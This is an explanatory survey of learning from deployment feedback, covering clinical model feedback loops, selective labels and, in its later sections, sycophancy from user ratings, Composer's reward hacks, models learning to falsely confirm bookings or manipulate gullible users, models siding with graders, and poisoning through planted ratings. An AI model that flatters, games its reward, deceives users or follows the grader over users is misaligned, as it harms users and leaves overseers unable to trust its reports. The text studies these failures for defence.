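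The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 hospital stays from a period of more than two decades. They trained a model to predict death within 48 hours, changed the outcome to "died" for every patient it wrongly flagged, and retrained it on that year's altered records. They repeated this for each following year. Even a moderate error rate can corrupt a large share of such records. If 10% of patients die and the model wrongly flags 20% of the rest, there will be 18 false deaths for every 10 real ones. The retrained model increasingly predicts its own earlier output. Anyone who measures it against the altered records may conclude that it is stable or even improving.

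Simpler models declined less in this simulation, because large networks fitted the false labels more closely. In a parallel test on income data, frequent retraining did much more damage when the developer discarded old records than when it kept them. On the hospital records, the crude remedy of training only on patients the model had not flagged worked best. Methods for picking out the false labels worked poorly, and on a set of credit records none did better than chance.

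These are worst-case results, since Adam and colleagues assumed that every false alarm came true. They also left out correct alarms that prevent the outcome. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such alarms in 2023, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that after a single retraining, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of surviving patients it leaves unflagged).

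Using one model can also spoil the records used to train another. When the simulated hospitals first used a model to predict kidney injury and then trained a new one to predict death, the new one lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains why with the example of sepsis. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. Vaid recommends that hospitals log which patients a prediction has affected. Without that log, a developer can't even follow the crude rule of leaving those patients out.

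Both simulations depend on assumptions about how doctors respond to a prediction, so their figures are not forecasts for real hospitals. In more recent work, Valdrighi and colleagues give the underlying problem a firmer mathematical basis. Practice has been slower to develop. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, published in 2026, argues that academic medicine still has no systematic science of retraining.

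### When customers keep their data

Sometimes good records exist but the developer can't use them. GitHub, for example, doesn't train on data from its business customers. A product with millions of users can leave many of them out of its training data and still have plenty, but a specialised product may have only a few customers, and they may differ greatly in size. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines three hospitals in Tennessee that use the same risk model. The largest supplied between 88% and 97% of each year's records, so if it had refused to share them, only 3% to 12% would have been left.

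Privacy rules can restrict the trained model as well as the records. SPARRA's developers built version 4 in a secure environment without internet access, and could not take the model out because it might leak patient information. They had to prepare the data again and retrain the model in another secure environment before the health service could use it.

### Checking cases the system would have skipped

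The scan tool's developer could ask a doctor to reread a random tenth of the scans that the tool doesn't flag. If the tool flags four scans a day, the doctor would reread about 1,300 scans a year and find about 15 of the 146 missed bleeds. Each of these stands for about ten missed bleeds, so the developer can give it ten times the normal weight in training. An estimate from only 15 cases is rough, and the true number of missed bleeds could easily be anywhere from 80 to 250, but the developer would know that the tool misses bleeds and have some examples of them.

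This is essentially one of Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's algorithms, which occasionally tastes an apple it would otherwise have rejected. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applied it to a language system that queried an expert only when it predicted that the expert would disagree with a simple rule. The researchers had to use more random checks when some answers were much more common than others. A hospital looking for a rare condition would also have to use more of them.

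A simulation by Adam and colleagues gives some support to random checks. Correcting half of the model's errors at random preserved its accuracy better over the years than halving the number of errors with a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some that the model made with high confidence.

Theorists have shown that one-sided, or "apple-tasting", feedback need not prevent learning. According to *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, any set of rules that a program can learn with full feedback in the simplest standard setting can also be learned with apple-tasting feedback, without choosing at random which apples to taste. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) considers a learner that can choose which case to look at next, as a developer with a stock of old scans could. Both papers assume that the learner gets the right answer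 whenever it tastes an apple, which most hospitals can't guarantee.

Random checks are easy with scans because someone can reread them later. To run similar checks, a lender would have to lend money to people it expects to default, and a court would have to release defendants it considers dangerous. Developers may have another source of answers when several people make the same kind of decision. If applicants reach loan officers more or less at random, a strict officer's rejected applicants will resemble some of those a lenient officer approved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows how much a developer can infer from this. The comparison doesn't help with applicants whom every officer would reject.

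Valdrighi and colleagues suggest another way to include rejected applicants in training. The developer sets a plausible range for each person's chance of repaying and trains the model against the worst case in that range. In lending experiments, this method performed almost as well as training on everyone's outcomes. The worst-case guarantee weakens as the ranges widen and as the lender rejects more people, so the method helps most when the lender already knows something about the applicants it rejects.

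### Leaving some people out of the system's reach

Random checks can't show what would have happened to a patient without treatment. To learn that, the developer needs some patients whose care the model didn't influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a holdout set, a group of patients whose doctors don't use the model's score. The developer trains the next version on data from that group. A larger group makes the next version better but deprives more patients of the score's benefits.

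The researchers prove that with a well-chosen size, the total loss for a population of N people grows in proportion to N^(2/3). The loss per person falls as N^(−1/3), so a population a thousand times larger loses a tenth as much per person. Small hospitals, which have the fewest records, therefore have the largest loss per patient.

*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) considers three ways to measure a model when some patients receive an intervention. A hospital could pause the intervention, but it would have to find other work for the staff who provide it. It could run a randomised trial and measure the model only on untreated patients, but this wastes the other patients' data. The paper's own method uses both groups. It estimates each treated patient's chance of having the outcome without treatment, and weights the records accordingly.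 In the paper's tests, this picked the best of several models more reliably than using untreated patients alone. The method still requires a randomised trial, and hospitals with few patients would gain the most from it.

When a hospital can't run a trial, it can compare patients just above the treatment threshold with patients just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that change. If the hospital treats patients above a 10% risk at first and above 15% later, someone with a 12% risk gets treatment only in the earlier period. The comparison works only if doctors can't adjust the inputs to get a patient treated.

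### Pooling records and asking experts

Small hospitals could combine their records. Brown and colleagues tested this with LACE+, a score that predicts whether a patient will die or return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. They tried only to recalibrate the score, adjusting its percentages to match how often these outcomes really happen, and not to retrain it. According to published statistical guidelines, even recalibration takes more records than a small hospital has.

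| Hospital | Records needed to recalibrate | Records available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban main hospital | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| Smaller hospital 1 | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller hospital 2 | 15,299 | 905 |

Pooling supplied enough records but hardly helped the smaller hospitals. The main hospital's patients made up so much of the total that the result was almost the same as recalibrating on them alone. Repeating the local records until there were enough worked for the hospital with 3,187 records but not for the one with 905, probably because the adjustment fitted the quirks of a few patients. In a separate simulation with intensive care data, using a neural network to generate artificial patients that resembled the real ones worked best. Artificial patients can smooth out noise, but they can't supply kinds of cases the hospital has never recorded.

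Pooling data from different places can work better if the developer allows for differences between them. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that data from other regions generally improved a model's risk estimates when the researchers also adjusted its overall risk level for each region.

Experts can supply some of the missing answers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using experts' judgement as the label in cases where they consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in simulations modelled on a child abuse hotline, where an outcome is known only if staff decide to follow up the call. Combining expert judgements with known outcomes gave the best results in every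 simulation except in one known failure case. However, if the experts all make the same mistake, the model will learn it.

Adam and colleagues point out that seeing the model's prediction may bias a doctor. They recommend recording the doctor's opinion both before and after she sees the prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting everyone's work.

### Learning more from each correction

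A correction that includes a reason can cover many cases. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers doctors' questions about clinical trials. An expert can approve an answer, correct a value, or explain the rule for calculating it. The system stores approved answers as examples. For corrected values, a language model writes a short program that reproduces them. When there are at least six different values, the system hides 30% of them and accepts the program only if it reproduces at least 90% of the hidden values and at least 90% of the rest. An accepted program can then answer every question of the same type.

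This is a form of stored memory, and it suits a product with few users because a single correction can take effect at once. The researchers used 299 questions for feedback and kept 1,201 for testing. The feedback came from reference answers instead of experts, so the experiment tests the method with feedback that is always right. Stored memory also can't change a model's behavior as broadly as training can. A note can record how a hospital defines a term, but it can't easily improve a model's ability to detect a faint bleed.

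A developer who starts from a general model needs less local feedback. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* recommends Bayesian updating for small samples. This method adjusts the existing model's numbers only as far as the new records justify, so the developer doesn't have to wait for another large dataset.

But the general model has to be good at the local task already. *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* tested a published model on 348 patients at a new site. Its c-statistic there was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. The c-statistic is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Recalibration corrected the predicted percentages, but neither it nor refitting the model to the local patients with the same six inputs improved the ranking.

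### When a little feedback is enough

A narrow task can also make learning easier. If the outcome is clear and the model is small, a few hundred or a few thousand cases may be enough to keep it accurate. The best evidence comes from updating clinical risk scores.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from a 2015 survey of American school students. It uses 14 answers about topics such as bullying and sleep to estimate whether a student has reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then applied the unchanged score to four later surveys. It ranked students equally well through 2023 (c-statistic 0.852 to 0.860) but overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

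Adjusting one number largely fixed this. The adjustment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which changes the percentages but not the ranking. In 2017, the required factor was about 0.77, which turns a predicted risk of 10% into 7.8%. The adjusted score met the researchers' standard for accurate percentages in 76% to 88% of repeated trials with 1,000 new records, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. Refitting the whole score on 250 records, which typically included 19 to 27 attempts, made it worse. In 2021, the original score was still accurate, and updating it mostly added noise.

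Schnellinger and colleagues found similar results for lung transplants. The table shows results for updates that each used one quarter's patients. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Adjust the overall risk level | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
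| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Refitting matched the simple adjustment when the researchers used two years of records for each update, but it never clearly beat it. Frequent retraining isn't always necessary. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues monitored a kidney-injury model for six years. One retraining and two recalibrations gave more accurate percentages than leaving the model unchanged or retraining it every year. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised a model's c-statistic from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave 0.892.

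These results seem to conflict with the 15,000 records that Brown and colleagues' small hospitals needed, in large part because the standards differ. The guidelines aim for a precise estimate at each site, whereas Schnellinger and colleagues asked only whether an update was better than none. By that lower standard, the small Tennessee hospitals also benefited, because recalibrating on their own few records moved the percentages closer to the truth on average, though with more variation.

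The opposing argument therefore holds for small models when the outcome of every case is known. Ma and colleagues had a representative sample of students, and the transplant registry followed patients whatever the model had predicted for them, so neither study had to deal with one-sided feedback. The repair was also simple. Changing the overall risk level can correct a scan tool that raises too many alarms, but it can't teach the tool to recognise a kind of bleed that it overlooks. Teaching it to do so means adjusting many of the network's weights, and a few dozen errors are very little evidence for that. A changed medical device may also need a regulator's approval.

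### Longer tasks and specialised models

Even Cursor may have to learn from less feedback. Programmers currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect coding models to work increasingly in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but "crisper", because the user would judge a finished task instead of a single edit. Cursor is adapting its training to this change.

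Clearer verdicts would only partly make up for having fewer of them. Suppose a developer wants to show that users now accept 72% of finished tasks instead of 70%. It would need about 8,100 tasks per version if every verdict were correct, and about three times as many if one verdict in five were wrong at random. In this example, a reliable verdict is as useful as about three noisy ones, but a task that takes several hours may replace dozens of short exchanges. A verdict on a whole task also doesn't show which step went wrong.

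Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, whose code follows different patterns from most. Live use suits this well because the records come from the people the model is meant to serve. But specialising divides the data between versions. A firm with 200 programmers who each hand over five long tasks a day would produce 1,000 verdicts daily, and would need about 16 days for the comparison above, far longer than Composer's current five-hour cycle. A specialised version would probably have to keep most of what the general model has learned and change only a little for each firm. Businesses would also have to agree to the use of their code, and might do so more readily if it trained only their own version.

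## When user feedback rewards the wrong behaviour

Even feedback from millions of users can teach a model the wrong thing. People often rate an answer before they know whether it was right or whether acting on it helped them. If pleasant answers earn better ratings than accurate ones, training will make the model more pleasant, and accuracy may suffer. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking, which means earning a higher reward without doing what the developer meant to reward.

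### Training a chatbot on heart emojis

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of this problem in a live product. The researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week.

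They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then fine-tuned a chatbot with 70 billion parameters on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They tested three versions that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, and each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

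| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, even a million messages give only rough estimates. The 9.7% rise could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, and the 28% rise could be anywhere from about 19% to 37%.

The chatbot said goodbye more often because many people give a heart to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one, so the reward model gave farewells high scores. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

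The same reward had more serious faults than needless goodbyes. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it rewarded accuracy only weakly. It also sometimes penalised correct refusals, because people rarely give them hearts. Safety scores fell in both versions. Han and colleagues limited the damage by keeping the weight on hearts low. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness.

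### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

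The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. Managers weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update.

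The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the withdrawn version "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

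Later reporting suggests that the internal warning was clearer than OpenAI's account implies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to The Decoder's summary of their reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the A/B tests favoured a version called HH because its users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to figures on what users liked than to the judgement of staff who had talked to the model.

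The case doesn't prove that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused it together, and it has not published a test of how much each one contributed. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B results are good. In its first statement, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction is harder because, as Han and colleagues warn, long-term signals such as whether users keep coming back can be much more difficult to predict from a model's responses. Return visits are also an unreliable sign of benefit, since they reportedly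 made HH look like the best version.

### How much sycophancy comes from feedback

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how a slight preference for agreement can grow. Suppose users sometimes state a false belief, and the model agrees with it in a share q of its answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the direction of change depends on the covariance between agreeing and the reward. If every answer either agrees or doesn't, this covariance is

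q(1 − q) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing).

If the result is positive, a small amount of training makes agreement more common. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time (q = 0.2), and the average reward is 0.60 for agreeing and 0.55 for correcting the user. The result is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.008. If the gap in reward stays the same, the increase speeds up until the model agrees half of the time, because q(1 − q) rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

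Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop this growth. In the example, subtracting 0.05 from the reward for agreeing would close the gap. The difficulty for a live product is knowing when to apply the penalty, because the system should agree when a user says something true.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took that distinction into account when they looked for a bias towards agreement in three datasets where people had compared answers and chosen the one they preferred. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

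| Collection | Who judged the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the role of users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, comparing answers to their own questions | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, the collection most like feedback from a live product, people strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Some of these groups may contain only a little over 100 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers suggest that people may judge answers differently when choosing one for themselves than when asked to evaluate one.

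Sycophancy also has sources other than feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure it at successive stages of training in three openly documented models. When the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because none of the three models was learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product.

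Stored notes about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree inappropriately, even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A company whose chatbot becomes more flattering after release therefore has to check the memory system as well as the latest training.

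### Composer's two reward hacks

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned two ways to avoid bad rewards while being trained on live use every five hours. Both exploited gaps in how Cursor turned the model's behaviour into a reward.

Composer sometimes makes a broken call to a tool, such as one for reading files, and the tool can't run. Cursor originally discarded these attempts from training, so they could never receive a negative reward. As a result, Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

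Under rewards like those for Cursor's Tab model, an edit that programmers will probably reject loses reward on average. Composer could avoid that loss by making a broken call, which had no effect on training, just as Tab can avoid it by suggesting nothing. Each rejected edit makes similar edits less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including broken calls. Cursor had left this option open by accident, and Jackson and colleagues removed it by counting broken calls as negative examples.

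The other hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if engineers hadn't noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

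Jackson and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live use than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

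That last condition is the weak point, because in both hacks the reward failed to capture what users wanted. Programmers could see that they had received a question instead of an edit, but their reactions didn't automatically correct the model. Engineers had to find the problem through a separate measurement and fix the reward. Real users help most when they can see a failure, react to it, and have that reaction counted.

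### Failures that users can't see

The airline customers in Kongsilp's simulation thanked the model for cancellations it hadn't made, because they couldn't see the booking database. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on such reactions can teach a model to deceive. They started with a language model of 8 billion weights that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the first model's answers. They used KTO, the method that learns from good and bad labels, to train the first model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

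In one set of conversations, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Real customers might not discover a false confirmation until they reached the airport, long after their rating had been used in training.

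Some harms are difficult to notice because they change what the user believes. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this in thumbs ratings from real users of Claude. The share of positive ratings was above average for conversations that appeared to have actually distorted someone's view of reality, but well below average for those that appeared to have distorted someone's value judgements or actions. People may be more likely to recognise that they did something they regret than that they now believe something false. If so, training on more ratings would discourage behaviour that leads users to actions they regret, but reinforce behaviour that leads them to false beliefs.

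### Learning to manipulate a few users

Feedback from sensible users may not stop a model from learning to give harmful answers to the users who reward them. Williams and colleagues tested this with conversations modelled on therapy, in which simulated users talked about problems such as drug use or violence. Most of these users were independent and rewarded sound advice. A minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement to give in to a harmful desire. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

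Feedback from the majority of users didn't prevent the bad behaviour towards the gullible minority, because a model that could use background details to distinguish the two groups could answer them differently and earn high ratings from both. This happened even when those details didn't explicitly say that a user was gullible. An average over all users would barely change, because 98% of them would still get good answers.

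The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but even when these made up as much as 75% of it, the harmful behaviour didn't fall much. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it led to a different kind of manipulation. The filter caught false confirmations, so the model stopped producing them and more often steered users away from booking, which the filter was much less likely to flag as harmful.

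These experiments had no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful answers to earn good ratings. They acknowledge that one set of conversations, in which bad advice led to good experiences, was unrealistic. The results therefore show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many users of a real product do this.

Sharma and colleagues' ratings and Meta's A/B test have since provided some evidence from real people. In Meta's test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be easiest to influence emotionally, but the reward hacking that Han and colleagues found there consisted mainly of cheerful farewells. Neither study found a released model singling out susceptible users. Detecting this would require breaking down the results by type of user, because effects on a small group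 may not show up in an average.

### Models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, the process that assigns the reward is called the grader. It may be a program that runs tests, another model, or software that interprets clicks. A model may also learn a more general strategy than pleasing users, which is to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model can score well on many tasks, even when the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want. When the grader rewards what both want, nobody can identify such a model by watching what it does.

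*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate these preferences. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two. None of the documents described how an AI model had responded to these preferences. If both copies then wrote code in the style they associated with the grader, they were following the grader over the users. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and choose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

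They applied this method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that the later checkpoints had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in the documents generally.

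Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make the late checkpoint less honest, since it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. But once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept its promise. Good behaviour of this kind could disappear when the model believes that nobody is grading it.

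Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass by altering the tests. Switching the grader's preferred coding style had a larger effect on how often these models used that style than it had on the original models. The effect rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

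Højmark and colleagues note several limits. All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short coding problems. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't detect. Because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages don't describe the model OpenAI released.

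The researchers also didn't test a model trained on live feedback. In that setting, the grader would be the software that turns users' reactions into rewards, and a model could learn to follow what the software counts instead of what the user wants. Composer's broken tool calls are an example of this, but they don't show that Composer had any concept of a grader. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can pick up a narrow trick because that trick has earned reward before.

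### Users who manipulate the feedback

Some users, unlike those in the examples so far, try to spoil a system on purpose. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016, and users soon got it to post offensive messages. By Friday, the company's head of research had said Microsoft was "deeply sorry", according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

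Dishonest ratings are harder to spot than offensive messages. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether one person with an ordinary account could change a model for everybody by planting such ratings. They simulated this with models of about 7 billion weights, mixing planted ratings with ordinary preference data. When a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were planted, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

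Planted ratings changed the model's behaviour even when honest ratings far outnumbered them. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false statement 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the total. The researchers think this is because planted ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them.

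The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. False facts rarely appeared until the number of planted ratings was very high, and even 5,000 produced false statements in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of answers with just 200 planted ratings, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and the ratings only had to make it more likely. The experiments didn't include the private safeguards of commercial products, so they show that the weakness exists, but not how easily someone could exploit it in a particular chatbot.

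If the absolute number of planted ratings matters most, a developer should limit how many each person can contribute. For public leaderboards where people vote for the better of two chatbots, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends requiring people to sign in and limiting the votes from each account. Lowering the limit from 100 votes to 10 multiplies the minimum number of accounts an attacker needs by ten. A lower limit also reduces the influence of honest people who rate often, who may supply a large share of a small product's feedback.

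The same study tested a check that compares each person's votes with the usual pattern and flags anyone whose votes would be very unlikely from an honest user. With the threshold the researchers chose, the check would wrongly flag about one honest user in a hundred. It caught careless manipulators but missed those who used the public rankings to imitate normal voting. The researchers concluded that such defences can make manipulation much more expensive but can't stop someone with enough resources. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) considers discarding individual votes that strongly contradict past results, and also finds that a thorough defence is difficult. In a product that learns from use, such a filter could also discard honest complaints, because accurate ratings will contradict past results when a new version has suddenly become worse.

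Judging a user's whole record can work better than judging each rating separately. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a classifier on messages that simulated users had labelled as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 31% with no defence and 19% after the researchers removed individual labels that looked wrong. It fell to 12% when they also removed everything from users with too many suspicious labels, not far above the 8% they got by removing exactly the bad examples.

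The defence failed against trolls who submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all as safe. When half of the users did this, the error rate was 28% with the defence and 21% without it. The defence uses a model trained on the same users' labels to decide which labels look wrong, so consistent false labels can mislead that model too. A developer can avoid this circularity by checking a sample of ratings against answers from people it trusts, but this brings back some of the cost that learning from users was supposed to save.

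## What testing before release can and cannot show, compared with live use

Users' ratings can be mistaken or dishonest, so a developer also needs measurements that don't depend on those ratings. Most of these measurements come from testing before release, when the developer can choose the tasks, work out the right answers and try dangerous requests without customers seeing the results.

### What developers test

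Capability tests measure what a model can do. SWE-Bench consists of real programming problems, and AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students. The results matter for safety as well as sales, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

Misuse tests measure whether the model will help with something harmful or produce forbidden content. OpenAI, for example, has a set called Challenging Prompts, which contains real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Behaviour tests give the model a chance to do something its developer doesn't want. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model could break its promise to a supervisor.

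Red-teamers are expert attackers who try to defeat a model's safeguards by any means they can find. At the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, they look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a large improvement, but the safeguards still failed. The institute tests leading systems both before and after release and uses its findings to help companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

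### Why good results may not carry over

Tests can miss a fault that nobody thought to look for, as OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of GPT-4o. In November 2025, the company's new model GPT-5.1 began a new kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

Prompts chosen for their difficulty also misrepresent how often a model fails in live use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts with the responses ChatGPT users later received in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the prompts about hateful content but produced such content in 39 of every 100,000 live responses, a rate about 146 times lower.

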